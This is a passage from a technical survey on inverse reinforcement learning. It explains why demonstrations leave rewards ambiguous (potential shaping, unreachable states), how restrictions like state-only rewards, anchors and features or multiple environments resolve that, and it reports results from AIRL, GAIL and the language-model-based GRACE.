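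For the expert who always presses button 1, the learner can choose any reward for that button in each room. The demonstrations then only set an upper limit on the rewards for button 2. Suppose button 1 gives a reward of 0 in Right and 10 in Left. The values of the rooms are then 0 and 10, and the reward for button 2 can be at most −5 in Right and 5 in Left. Returning to Left would let the expert collect the 10 again, but the penalty for going back cancels the gain. Metelli and colleagues prefer to estimate the whole set of compatible rewards and postpone choosing one.

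### The rewards that fit a soft-optimal expert

A soft-optimal expert also reveals something about the size of the reward. The formulas for its policy and value combine into π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ). Taking logarithms and inserting the definition of Q gives

τ log π(a|s) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′) | s, a] − V(s)

and therefore

r(s, a) = τ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′) | s, a].

The learner knows the policy, the temperature, the discount factor and the dynamics, but it doesn't know V. And any V will do. To see this, choose a number v(s) for each state, however arbitrary, and use the last formula to define a reward from it. If v were the value function for this reward, the Q values would be r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′) | s, a] = τ log π(a|s) + v(s). The right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation would then be

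τ log Σₐ exp(log π(a|s) + v(s)/τ) = v(s) + τ log Σₐ π(a|s) = v(s)

since the probabilities add up to one. So v does solve the equation, and because the equation has only one solution, v is the value function. The soft-optimal policy for the constructed reward is exp((Q − v)/τ), which is the observed policy.

This is Cao and colleagues' theorem for a single environment. Each choice of v gives exactly one reward that fits, and no other rewards fit. Setting v = 0 gives the reward τ log π(a|s), which merely restates the behaviour.

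We can also count how many numbers in the reward remain undetermined. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one, so n remain undetermined, one per state. In the two-room house, the reward has four entries and the record determines two combinations of them, which leaves two numbers free. One of these is the harmless added constant.

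Cao and colleagues trace the ambiguity to the Q value, which combines an action's immediate reward with the later rewards it leads to. The expert's choices depend on the total, so they can't show how much comes from each part.

Any two rewards that fit the same soft-optimal expert are related in a simple way. Call them r₁ and r₂, with value functions V₁ and V₂. Subtracting one formula from the other removes the policy, and if Φ stands for V₁ − V₂, what remains is

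r₂(s, a) − r₁(s, a) = γ E[Φ(s′) | s, a] − Φ(s).

This is potential shaping, with Φ as the potential. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The reason is visible along a single trajectory, where the extra rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves only the potential of the starting state. The expert doesn't control where it starts, so the total gives it no reason to act differently. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) describes shaping as inflating the current period's reward and reducing the next period's.

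### The room or the button

The two-room expert could instead receive a reward of 0.5 for each press of button 1, in either room, and nothing for being in Right or Left. Apart from an added constant, this is the reward τ log π(a|s) again, so the expert still presses button 1 in 62.2 per cent of steps, as it would if it received 1 for each step in Right. The two rewards differ by potential shaping, with a potential of 1 in Right and 0 in Left. However long the learner watches the expert, it can't tell whether the expert is rewarded for being in Right or for pressing button 1.

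Mixtures of the two rewards also fit the record. If the expert receives c per step in Right and b per press of button 1, the log-odds of pressing button 1 are b + 0.5c, so any b and c with b + 0.5c = 0.5 fit. Every reward function of room and button that fits the record has this form, up to an added constant.

After the electrician's visit, button 1 leads to Left, and the log-odds of pressing it become b − 0.5c. The table shows what a soft-optimal agent does under four of the rewards that fit the demonstrations. The last column leaves out the first step, when the agent has not yet moved.

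| Reward per step in Right | Reward per press of button 1 | Presses of button 1 before rewiring | Time in Right after rewiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 62.2% | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0 | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| −1 | 1 | 62.2% | 18.2% |

The second row describes the true expert. An agent with the button reward in the third row spends 37.8 per cent of its time in Right, but never goes there if it maximises that reward without randomness. The fourth row describes an agent that dislikes Right but tolerates it for the sake of the button. So the record doesn't even establish whether being in Right is good or bad for the expert.

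Ng, Harada and Russell's shaping result holds in every environment because it lets the reward depend on the state the agent actually reaches. Shaping the room reward in this way, with the same potential, produces a reward of 0.5 for arriving in Right. An agent with that reward still tries to reach Right after the rewiring, as the expert would. Shaping does damage here because a reward written as a function of state and action can only use the average over next states under the old dynamics. In the original house, arriving in Right and pressing button 1 are the same event, so "0.5 for arriving in Right" becomes "0.5 for pressing button 1", which makes the old wiring part of the reward.

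A learner could rule out the button reward by assuming that only rooms matter, or test it by watching the expert in a house with different wiring.

### Places the expert never goes

Demonstrations provide no information about rewards in states that the expert cannot reach. If the house has a cellar that neither button opens, the learner can give the cellar a reward of 1,000 or −1,000 and still reproduce every trajectory. The choice matters only if the cellar later becomes reachable, for example because somebody installs a door.

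A soft-optimal expert eventually takes every action, so the only states it never visits are those that no sequence of actions could reach. A perfect maximiser can also avoid states it could easily have reached, as the driver who never left the middle lane did. Suppose an expert starts in Right and always presses button 1. It never enters Left, so the learner may suppose that every button press in Left gives a reward of 100. If pressing button 1 in Right gives 0, staying in Left forever would be worth 200, or 100 from one step away, so the learner must also suppose that pressing button 2 in Right gives −100 or less. Otherwise the expert would have gone to Left. Skalse and colleagues prove in general that rewards in the unvisited states are almost unconstrained, but the routes into those states must be unattractive enough to explain why the expert stayed away.

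The theorems so far apply to finite lists of states and actions, but a car's speed and steering angle vary continuously. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result for soft-optimal experts to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, in tasks with a fixed number of steps. Two rewards produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ by potential shaping plus a change that the expert has zero probability of encountering. For example, a driver whose speed varies smoothly has zero probability of driving at exactly 50 km/h at a given moment, so no data can determine the reward at that speed, but no plan is likely to depend on it either.

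They also give a test for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They treat a proposed change in the weights as a reward of its own. The change is undetectable if, under that reward, every action the expert takes is exactly as good as its policy is on average. The same idea works in the two-room house, although it has no last step. If the weight on Right falls by 1 and the weight on button 1 rises by 0.5, pressing button 1 gains 0.5 now and loses 0.5 × 1 a step later, so the change is undetectable.

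Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the undetectable changes to the weights are the same whatever the true weights are. Before collecting any demonstrations, a researcher who knows the features and the dynamics can therefore work out which combinations of weights will stay unknown.

### What other kinds of data leave open

Besides demonstrating a task, a person can provide data about a reward by comparing or scoring recorded trajectories. Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward cannot be detected from each kind of data, even in unlimited amounts. They let the reward depend on the next state as well as on the current state and the action, which creates an extra ambiguity. Suppose a button works 90 per cent of the time. A reward of 1 for pressing it, whether or not it works, has the same average as a reward of 0 when it works and 10 when it fails. An expert who maximises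 average reward will behave identically under both. Skalse and colleagues call such a change a redistribution over next states.

In the table, a noisy comparison is one where the log-odds of preferring one trajectory to another are proportional to the difference in their discounted rewards. A piece is any part of a trajectory, including a single step. An impossible transition is one that the dynamics never produce, such as button 1 leading to Left in the original house. An unreachable transition is one that cannot occur in any trajectory that begins in a permitted starting state.

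| Unlimited data | Changes to the reward that the data do not detect |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a soft-optimal expert | Potential shaping, redistribution over next states, and any change to unreachable transitions |
| Demonstrations by a perfect maximiser who uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states the expert visits |
| The exact discounted reward of each whole trajectory | Shaping with a potential of zero in every starting state, and any change to unreachable transitions |
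| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and any change to unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of pieces of trajectories | Any change to impossible transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of pieces | Any change to impossible transitions, multiplication by a positive number and, in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and leaves zeros at zero |

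Boltzmann-rational experts leave the same changes undetected as soft-optimal ones.

If every trajectory starts in Left, the room and button rewards give each trajectory the same total. For instance, pressing button 1 forever earns 0 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 under the room reward and 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 under the button reward. With such data, even an expert who reported the exact total for each trajectory could not help the learner decide between the two rewards.

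Asking the expert to compare short pieces would quickly distinguish the two rewards. For example, the expert could choose between one step in Right that ends with button 2 and one step in Left that ends with button 1, with a temperature of 1. Under the room reward, the first piece is worth 1 and the second 0, so the expert picks the first 73.1 per cent of the time. Under the button reward, the pieces are worth 0 and 0.5, so the expert picks the first 37.8 per cent of the time. The choice rates differ because the two pieces start in different rooms and stop before the later potentials can cancel.

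Noisy comparisons also reveal more than error-free ones, because a person's error rate shows how much better one piece is than the other, while error-free comparisons show only which is better. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends heavily on the errors following the assumed formula exactly and on unlimited data. If a person's mistakes come from tiredness or inattention, their frequency may not reflect the reward at all.

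### Which gaps matter for a later use

An undetected change in the reward matters only if it alters the result the learner wants. Skalse and colleagues therefore consider a kind of data sufficient for a use if any two rewards that produce the same data also produce the same result.

Nearly everything in the table is sufficient for finding an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from. A learner who has settled on the button reward will conclude that always pressing button 1 is best in the original house, which is also right for the room reward. The exception is error-free comparisons, which reveal the order of the rewards but not their relative sizes. Suppose a task consists of a single choice between a guaranteed reward of 1 and a coin toss for 3 or 0. Error-free comparisons show that 3 is better than 1 and that 1 is better than 0, but they would show the same order if the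 3 were really 1.5. The coin toss gives an average reward of 1.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second, so it is the better choice only in the first.

Predicting how often a soft-optimal person will press each button also requires knowing the size of the reward. In the original environment, demonstrations by a soft-optimal expert are enough to make this prediction, but demonstrations by a perfect maximiser are not.

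Transfer to new dynamics is harder still. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the reward may depend on the next state, a learned reward can fit the demonstrations perfectly and still give any average reward to each action whose effects have changed. Suppose the button that works 90 per cent of the time works only 80 per cent of the time in a new environment. A reward of −10 when it works and 90 when it fails averages 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 90 = 0 in the old environment, the same as no reward. In the new one it averages 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 90 = 10, so an agent with this reward would go out of its way to press the button.

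The proof requires only that the old and new probabilities differ, so that the learner can always solve the two equations. It puts no limit on the size of the rewards. The result is therefore less worrying when the probabilities change only slightly, because the rewards must then be large. If the button's reliability had fallen only from 90 to 89 per cent, the same construction would have needed rewards of −100 and 900. A learner restricted to smaller rewards would avoid the worst of these errors.

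Skalse and colleagues point out that the theorem also does not apply if the reward depends only on the state and the action, because reward then cannot be redistributed over next states. Potential shaping is usually still possible, though, and the two-room house shows that it is enough to make transfer fail.

Combining kinds of data can narrow down the reward if they leave different ambiguities. Knowing every Q value would rule out potential shaping but not redistribution over next states, while knowing the total reward of every trajectory would do the reverse, so the two together determine more than either alone. But Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar ambiguities, and they suggest that data from several environments would reduce them.

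## Restricting the form of the reward

Demonstrations by a soft-optimal expert in one environment leave one number per state undetermined in the reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, for rewards that depend on states and actions, reliable transfer to new environments requires determining these numbers up to an added constant. One way to determine them is to assume a particular form for the reward before fitting it. This rules out most of the rewards that fit the demonstrations, sometimes all but one. But the assumption adds no evidence about the expert, so the remaining reward is the expert's only if the assumption is true.

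### Rewards that depend only on the state

If an expert is trying to reach a place, it is natural to suppose that the reward depends on where the expert is and not on what it does there. The expert then prefers one action to another only because they lead to different states. For two actions a and b in the same state, the reward r(s) cancels from the difference between their Q values, which leaves

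τ log π(a|s) − τ log π(b|s) = γ E[V(s′) | s, a] − γ E[V(s′) | s, b].

The learner knows every term in these equations except V. With n states and k actions, there are n(k − 1) independent comparisons but only n unknown values, so the equations often have no solution. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward can explain the policy if and only if the equations have a solution.

In the two-room house, both rooms give the same equation, 0.5 = 0.5 × (V(Right) − V(Left)). This equation has a solution, so a reward that depends only on the room fits, and the learner correctly infers that the reward is exactly 1 higher in Right than in Left.

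An expert who pressed button 1 in 62 per cent of steps in Left and 30 per cent in Right would fail this check. The choices in Left imply that Right is worth about 1 more, while those in Right imply that it is worth 1.7 less. For such cases Cao and colleagues suggest a least-squares compromise, here −0.36, which keeps the reward's dependence on the action small but does not remove it.

But the check can't catch every false assumption. It also passes if the expert receives 0.5 for each press of button 1 and nothing for being in either room. The learner again concludes that the reward for being in Right is exactly 1 higher, but this time it is wrong. After the electrician swaps the wires, an agent that maximises the learned reward always presses button 2. It collects 0 out of a possible 1 under the expert's true reward, while the behavioural clone, which infers no reward, still collects 0.62.

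### When a state-only reward is unique

Even if the reward depends only on the state, some environments leave it undetermined. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) gives a condition for uniqueness called decomposability. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The condition holds if every state is linked to every other.

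Suppose a house has two floors with two rooms each. Every button press moves the expert to the other floor, and the button determines which room it enters. The two rooms on each floor are linked, but no room upstairs is linked to one downstairs. Adding 5 to the reward of both downstairs rooms doesn't change the expert's choices, because it spends every other step downstairs whatever it does. The learner can therefore compare the rewards of rooms on the same floor but can't compare rewards between floors, which it would need to do in a house where the agent could stay on one floor.

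Cao and colleagues point out that linked states are not always enough when the dynamics are random. If both buttons in the two-room house break, so that each leads to either room with equal probability, the rooms are still linked. But the buttons now have identical effects, so the expert's choice of button reveals nothing about the rooms. They prove that linking is the right condition if the dynamics are deterministic, or if each state has at least as many actions with independent effects as possible next states.

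Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a different condition. They require the rank of P − I to be one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy, and they argue that this is easy to satisfy in practice. The two-floor house satisfies this condition but its reward is still ambiguous, so the condition can't replace the one that Cao and colleagues give.

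### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists usually close the gap by declaring the reward of one option in every state. A common choice is an outside option, such as a shopper buying nothing, with a reward of zero. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the usual versions as a single requirement,

Σₐ μ(a|s) r(s, a) = g(s) for every state s,

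where the analyst chooses the policy μ, called the anchor, and the function g. If μ always takes one particular action and g is zero, that action has a reward of zero everywhere. If μ takes all actions equally often and g is zero, the rewards in each state add up to zero.

This supplies one equation per state, exactly as many as the demonstrations leave open. With a single anchor action a₀, the values must satisfy

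V(s) = g(s) − τ log π(a₀|s) + γ E[V(s′) | s, a₀],

which has one solution for any policy. The rewards of the other actions then follow from the policy and V. A state-only assumption can conflict with the data, but an anchor never does, so a good fit is no evidence that the analyst chose the right one.

If button 2 is the anchor in the two-room house, with a reward of zero in both rooms, the equation gives both rooms a value of 1.95 and button 1 a reward of 0.5 in either room. Making the rewards in each room add up to zero instead gives 0.25 for button 1 and −0.25 for button 2. Both versions match the button reward apart from a constant, and both would send an agent to the wrong room after the rewiring. The true expert receives 1 more for pressing button 2 in Right than in Left. To get this right, the analyst would have to set g to be 1 higher in Right, but the learner was supposed to discover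 that difference.

Hao and colleagues say that the anchor only selects one reward from those that fit, and their guarantees about transfer concern the selected reward. An anchor can do more if the analyst knows the option's true reward. A firm that closes for good earns nothing from the business afterwards, whatever state it was in before, so zero may accurately describe its later profits. Setting the reward of some ordinary action to zero because the software requires a number is much harder to defend.

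### Weighted sums of known features

The learner can also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as Abbeel and Ng did for driving, so it only has to find a few weights. The choice of features affects whether the demonstrations determine those weights. In the two-room house, using only "in Right" works, but if "pressed button 1" is also a feature, it is again unclear whether the reward is for being in the room or for pressing the button.

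Rolland and colleagues tested a longer list on a standard economic model of investment. A simulated firm has 20 possible levels of capital and 20 of productivity, and in each of the 400 resulting states, the firm chooses among 20 rates of investment. Productivity fluctuates regardless of what the firm does, so a reward that depended only on productivity would never influence the firm's choices, and observing more firms would not help recover it.

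They simulated two firms with the same reward, one facing more volatile productivity than the other. With no restriction on the reward, the equations linking the firms' policies to the unknown values had rank 552, but uniqueness up to a constant required 799. They then restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three features: sales, the capital left after depreciation, and investment. The rank became 803, equal to the number of unknowns (400 values for each firm plus the three weights), and the learner recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1. It also recovered the constant, because no weighted sum of these features is the same in every state.

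The restriction is practical as well as effective, because a company's accounts list all three quantities. But the experimenters had also built the true reward from exactly these three quantities. If managers cared about something else, such as the size of their workforce, the learner could still fit three weights to their data, and those weights would partly reflect that concern.

### From GAIL to AIRL

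These restrictions are easy to apply when the learner can list the states and solve the equations. The learner can do neither for a walking robot, so researchers train neural networks instead. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), from 2016, trains two networks against each other. One is the learner's policy. The other is a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a step came from the expert rather than the learner. The learner practises in the environment and adjusts its policy to make its steps look more like the expert's, while the discriminator keeps retraining on the new steps.

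The discriminator guides the learner during training, but it was not designed as a reusable reward. Suppose a learner in the two-room house still presses each button half the time. It spends 25 per cent of its steps pressing button 1 in Right, while the expert spends 39 per cent. The best discriminator therefore gives such a step a probability of 0.39/(0.39 + 0.25) = 0.61 of being the expert's, which encourages the learner to press button 1 there more often. Once the learner matches the expert, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every step, so its output would not teach a new agent which button to press.

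Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), keeps the contest and gives the discriminator a fixed form,

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / (exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a|s)),

where π is the learner's current policy, which the algorithm can look up, and f is the part it trains. In each round the learner collects trajectories with its current policy, and the algorithm adjusts f so that D separates the expert's steps from the learner's. The learner then improves its policy using the reward log D − log(1 − D). Substituting the formula for D turns this reward into f − log π, which is f plus an entropy bonus, so the learner is becoming a soft-optimal agent for f at temperature 1.

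When the learner matches the expert, D is again 0.5 everywhere. But D can equal 0.5 only if exp(f) equals π, so f ends up as the logarithm of the expert's policy, and the information that GAIL's discriminator loses survives in f. Without a further restriction this is still not much use, because log π is the reward that merely restates the expert's behaviour. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts,

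f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where g is the learned reward, restricted to the state, and h is a separate function that can absorb any potential shaping. After training, the learner keeps g and throws h away.

The reason this works can be followed in a few lines. For a soft-optimal expert with a state-only reward and deterministic dynamics, log π(a|s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). The trained f must equal this for every possible transition:

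g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s).

When we compare two transitions out of the same state, everything that depends on s cancels, so h − V must be equal in the two next states. If all states are linked, h − V is the same everywhere, and so is g − r, which means the learned g is the true reward plus a constant. In the two-room house, f is −0.47 for button 1 and −0.97 for button 2. This gap of 0.5 makes h(Right) − h(Left) equal to 1, and since f doesn't depend on the current room, g(Right) − g(Left) must also be 1.

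The theorem assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, that the dynamics are deterministic and link all states, and that training has reached its optimum. These assumptions don't protect against the expert who likes button 1, whose f is identical. Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that a reward which produces the right behaviour under all dynamics must depend only on the state. This converse is too strong if the reward may depend on the next state, because potential shaping based on the state actually reached is also harmless under all dynamics. It holds for rewards that depend on the current state and action, when the expert's own reward depends only on the state.

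### An altered maze and a disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tried AIRL on small random problems with 16 states and 4 actions, where one state had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. When g depended only on the state, AIRL recovered this reward up to a constant, and the recovered reward led to optimal behaviour after they replaced the dynamics. When g could also depend on the action, the recovered reward led to behaviour only slightly better than acting at random under the new dynamics.

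*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* then reports two larger transfer tests in simulation. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a maze, and the experimenters moved the wall to block the demonstrated route. In the other, a four-legged "ant" had learned to run forwards, and the experimenters shrank and disabled its two front legs. The table gives the paper's average scores over five runs, where higher is better. GAN-GCL is an earlier method that classifies whole trajectories instead of single steps.

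| Method | Learned reward depends on | Altered maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | State and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | State | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | State and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | State | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL policy, reused unchanged | No learned reward | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| RL on the true reward | True reward given | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was nearly as good as the true one. The disabled ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait that appeared in no demonstration. The other methods did not get the ant to move forward. The crawling ant still scored only 41 per cent of what the same RL algorithm achieved with the true reward.

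The two AIRL rows are the most informative comparison because they differ only in whether the reward may depend on the action. Comparing AIRL with GAN-GCL is less informative because AIRL had a simpler reward as well as a different training method. In these tests, AIRL's g was a linear function, while GAN-GCL used a two-layer neural network. Both tasks also suited the restriction, since reaching a place and moving forwards are easy to express in terms of states.

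Restricting the reward to the state reduced performance on benchmarks without transfer. With 50 demonstrations per task, AIRL with an action-dependent reward performed about as well as GAIL. The state-only version was close behind on most tasks but scored 892 on Half-Cheetah, a running task, against 1,840 for the action-dependent version and 1,811 for the expert. This may be partly because the usual Half-Cheetah reward penalizes large actions, which a state-only reward cannot do.

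Later researchers often found that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly. Zhang and colleagues trace much of this to the RL algorithm inside the training loop. They ran five transfer tests, three with mazes and two with ants, including one whose legs had doubled in length. Learning the reward with PPO, a standard RL algorithm, and then planning in the new environment with SAC, which adds an entropy bonus, worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Learning the reward with SAC gave poor results. They argue that the entropy term becomes part of the learned reward and brings in information about the old dynamics. Their derivation assumes that the learner has an entropy bonus and the expert does not, so the problem comes from misspecification and would not arise with a soft-optimal expert. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou,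 2024) similarly attributes the failures to variance in the RL algorithms rather than to AIRL itself, but its argument relies on the rank condition that the two-floor house satisfies.

### Rewards written as programs

A reward can also take the form of a short computer program, which people can read and correct. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) lists earlier work of this kind, including reward machines, which track the stages of a task, and programs inferred from examples. A preference for short programs doesn't by itself resolve the ambiguity, because "give 1 in Right" and "give 0.5 for button 1" are equally short.

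*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the program. The model sees some expert trajectories and some from an agent acting at random, then writes a set of Python functions that take a state and return a number. An evolutionary search improves these functions. In each generation, the model receives the code of a promising function and states that the function scored badly, and writes a revised version. The search keeps the functions with the best fitness, measured with AIRL's discriminator formula. In some experiments, the researchers also trained an agent on the best function and added its trajectories to the negative examples, so that the next round could fix any flaws the agent had exploited.

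Readable code makes a reward function easier for people to check. One early function for a "go to the object" task gave the full reward whenever the target disappeared from the grid, on the guess that the agent had picked it up. A later version gave the reward only when the target was directly in front of the agent. A person could have spotted the first rule by reading the code, but would have had little chance of finding it in the weights of a neural network.

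Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on 20 levels of BabyAI, a set of simulated grid worlds where an agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". GRACE received 8 expert trajectories per level and GAIL received 2,000. The table shows how often agents trained on each reward succeeded on selected levels. The researchers invented the three levels marked as new so that the language model could not have seen them in its training data.

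| Level | True reward | GAIL, 2,000 trajectories | GRACE, 8 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBall | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| OpenTwoDoors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| OpenDoorLoc | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| PickupLoc | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| OpenMatchingDoor (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| PlaceBetween (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| SortColors (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One reward for many levels | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

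Agents trained on GRACE's rewards sometimes outperformed agents trained on the true reward, because the true reward is given only on success, whereas GRACE's programs can give partial credit for getting closer. The scores therefore measure how easily an agent learns from a reward as well as whether the reward is right. The comparison with GAIL was also uneven, because GRACE's programs read a grid of numbers that labels each object and colour, while GAIL's discriminator was a small vision-language model that worked from images.

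In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, states are lists of continuous quantities such as joint angles. The table shows average returns over five runs, with two language models writing GRACE's code.

| Task | True reward | GRACE, GPT-4o | GRACE, Qwen3-Coder | GAIL, 10 trajectories | GAIL, 200 trajectories | AIRL, 200 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 1,902 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
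| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 790 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 3,871 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 4,772 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

GRACE did well on Ant. Its lead on Walker was small compared with the spread of nearly 600 points between runs. On Humanoid, which has the largest state, it fell behind both neural methods, and Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model struggles to reason about long arrays of numbers. Each reward took about 2,000 calls to the language model. The results list the number of trajectories for GAIL and AIRL but not for GRACE, so they don't show whether the claim about small data, which was based on BabyAI, also holds in MuJoCo. None of these tests changed the dynamics, as the disabled ant test did.

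### What an accuracy of 1.0 means

Sapora and colleagues report that GRACE's rewards reached an accuracy of 1.0 on all BabyAI levels. This accuracy means the reward scored every expert state above every negative one, which is a much weaker result than recovering the expert's reward. In the two-room house, if the expert's states were all in Right and the negative ones all in Left, a reward of 0.01 for Right would be as accurate as a reward of 100.

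The difficulty of the test depends on the negative examples. For tasks in a phone's Clock app, the researchers drew them from other apps, such as the calendar and the calculator, so a program that only checked which app was open could separate the positive examples from the negative ones. For BabyAI, they counted only the last state of each expert trajectory as positive, because a level ends when the agent succeeds. The learner therefore starts with the successful states labeled and has to infer what they have in common.

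GRACE's remaining mistakes were predictable. On OpenTwoDoors, it often wrote a reward that ignored the order in which the agent opened the doors. On SortColors, it sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. The negative examples didn't rule out these rewards because an agent acting at random almost never gets far enough to do the right things in the wrong order or place. Sapora and colleagues note that a single relevant counterexample would fix these mistakes.

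Eight trajectories can be enough only because the language model has already learned a great deal in training, including what "go to the red ball" normally means. The reward programs receive that instruction along with the state. *Weights or Skills?* (2026) describes a system called Eureka that used no demonstrations. It wrote reward code from a task description and the environment's source code, revised it using training results, and beat rewards written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks. The comparison with GRACE is loose because GRACE had no source code and no measure of success on the true task. Even so, Eureka's results make it likely that much of GRACE's advantage over GAIL comes from the language model and not from how GRACE uses the demonstrations.

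The new levels were meant to test this, and the results on them are less reassuring than the rest. Agents hardly ever solved PlaceBetween or SortColors even with the true reward, so those levels provide little evidence. On OpenMatchingDoor, the only new level that agents could usually solve, GRACE reached 0.35, compared with 0.79 for the true reward. One level is weak evidence, and GAIL did worse there with far more data. A more direct test would give the language model the instruction with no trajectories, and then with trajectories from an expert who wants something unusual, such as the one who likes pressing button 1.

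## Choosing the environments in which the expert demonstrates

Watching the same expert in a second environment can remove ambiguity about the reward through evidence, rather than by assuming a restriction on the reward. If the dynamics change, an action's immediate reward stays the same but the value of what follows it changes. Comparing the expert's behaviour in the two environments therefore shows how much each contributed to the expert's choices.

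### The two-room house under both wirings

Suppose the learner watches an expert in the original house, the electrician swaps the wires, and the learner watches again once the expert has got used to the new wiring. If the expert receives c per step in Right and b per press of button 1, the log-odds of pressing button 1 are b + 0.5c before the change and b − 0.5c after it. Adding and subtracting gives

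b = (before + after)/2 and c = before − after.

An expert who prefers Right presses button 1 in 62.2 per cent of steps before the change and 37.8 per cent after it. The log-odds are 0.5 and −0.5, so b = 0 and c = 1. An expert who likes pressing button 1 does so in 62.2 per cent of steps before and after the change, so b = 0.5 and c = 0. The learner recovers both rewards, including their size, without assuming that only rooms matter.

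The same works for any reward that depends on room and button. Such a reward has four entries, or three unknowns if we ignore an added constant. Let x(s) be the extra reward for pressing button 1 instead of button 2 in room s, and let z be the extra reward for pressing button 2 in Right instead of in Left. Write ℓ(s) for the log-odds of button 1 under the old wiring and ℓ′(s) under the new, and D and D′ for the difference in value between Right and Left. Then

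ℓ(s) = x(s) + 0.5D and ℓ′(s) = x(s) − 0.5D′.

Button 2 leads to the same place from either room, so the two rooms differ in value only through z and the observed choice probabilities:

D = z + log(1 + exp ℓ(Right)) − log(1 + exp ℓ(Left)),

and the same formula with ℓ′ gives D′. Subtracting the first pair of equations gives ℓ(s) − ℓ′(s) = 0.5(D + D′), in which z is the only unknown. Once the learner has z, it can compute D and then x(s). For the two experts above, the logarithms cancel because neither expert's choices depend on the room. The first expert has z = 1 and x = 0 in both rooms, and the second has z = 0 and x = 0.5.

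### A test that behaviour can fail

The learner has observed four log-odds and needed only three numbers to explain them. The leftover equation is

ℓ(Right) − ℓ(Left) = ℓ′(Right) − ℓ′(Left),

since both sides equal x(Right) − x(Left). In a single environment, some reward fits any behaviour, but here an expert can violate the equation, and then no reward that depends on room and button explains the record.

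An expert that receives 1 for every step that leaves it in the same room stays put 73.1 per cent of the time. Under the old wiring, it presses button 1 in 73.1 per cent of steps in Right and 26.9 per cent in Left, and under the new wiring the two percentages swap. The left-hand side of the test is then 2 and the right-hand side is −2. The expert fails even though it is maximising a reward, because that reward depends on where the button leads. A failure therefore shows that something in the assumed model is wrong, but it might be the form of the reward, soft optimality or the expert's knowledge of the wiring.

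The test misses some mistakes. An expert who prefers Right but hasn't noticed the electrician's visit keeps pressing button 1 in 62.2 per cent of steps, and the learner infers that the expert likes the button. The test also can't detect a wrong temperature. If the learner assumes a temperature of 2, it gets c = 2 and b = 0, and these values still fit the demonstrations.

A small error in the discount factor distorts the inferred reward much less when the expert demonstrates with both wirings. With one wiring, a learner that assumed a discount factor of 0.51 instead of 0.5 could infer a penalty of 51 for each press of button 1. With both wirings, the same learner infers c = 0.98 and b = 0.

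### When two environments are enough

Cao and colleagues prove the general result for soft-optimal experts. Each of the two environments gives an expression for the reward in terms of the observed policy and the unknown state values, and the two expressions must agree for every state and action. With n states and k actions, there are nk linear equations in 2n unknowns, the n state values in each environment.

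If the two environments are what Cao and colleagues call value-distinguishing, the reward that satisfies the equations for both experts "either does not exist" or is unique up to a constant. Two environments are value-distinguishing if the only change to the reward that potential shaping can produce in both is adding a constant.

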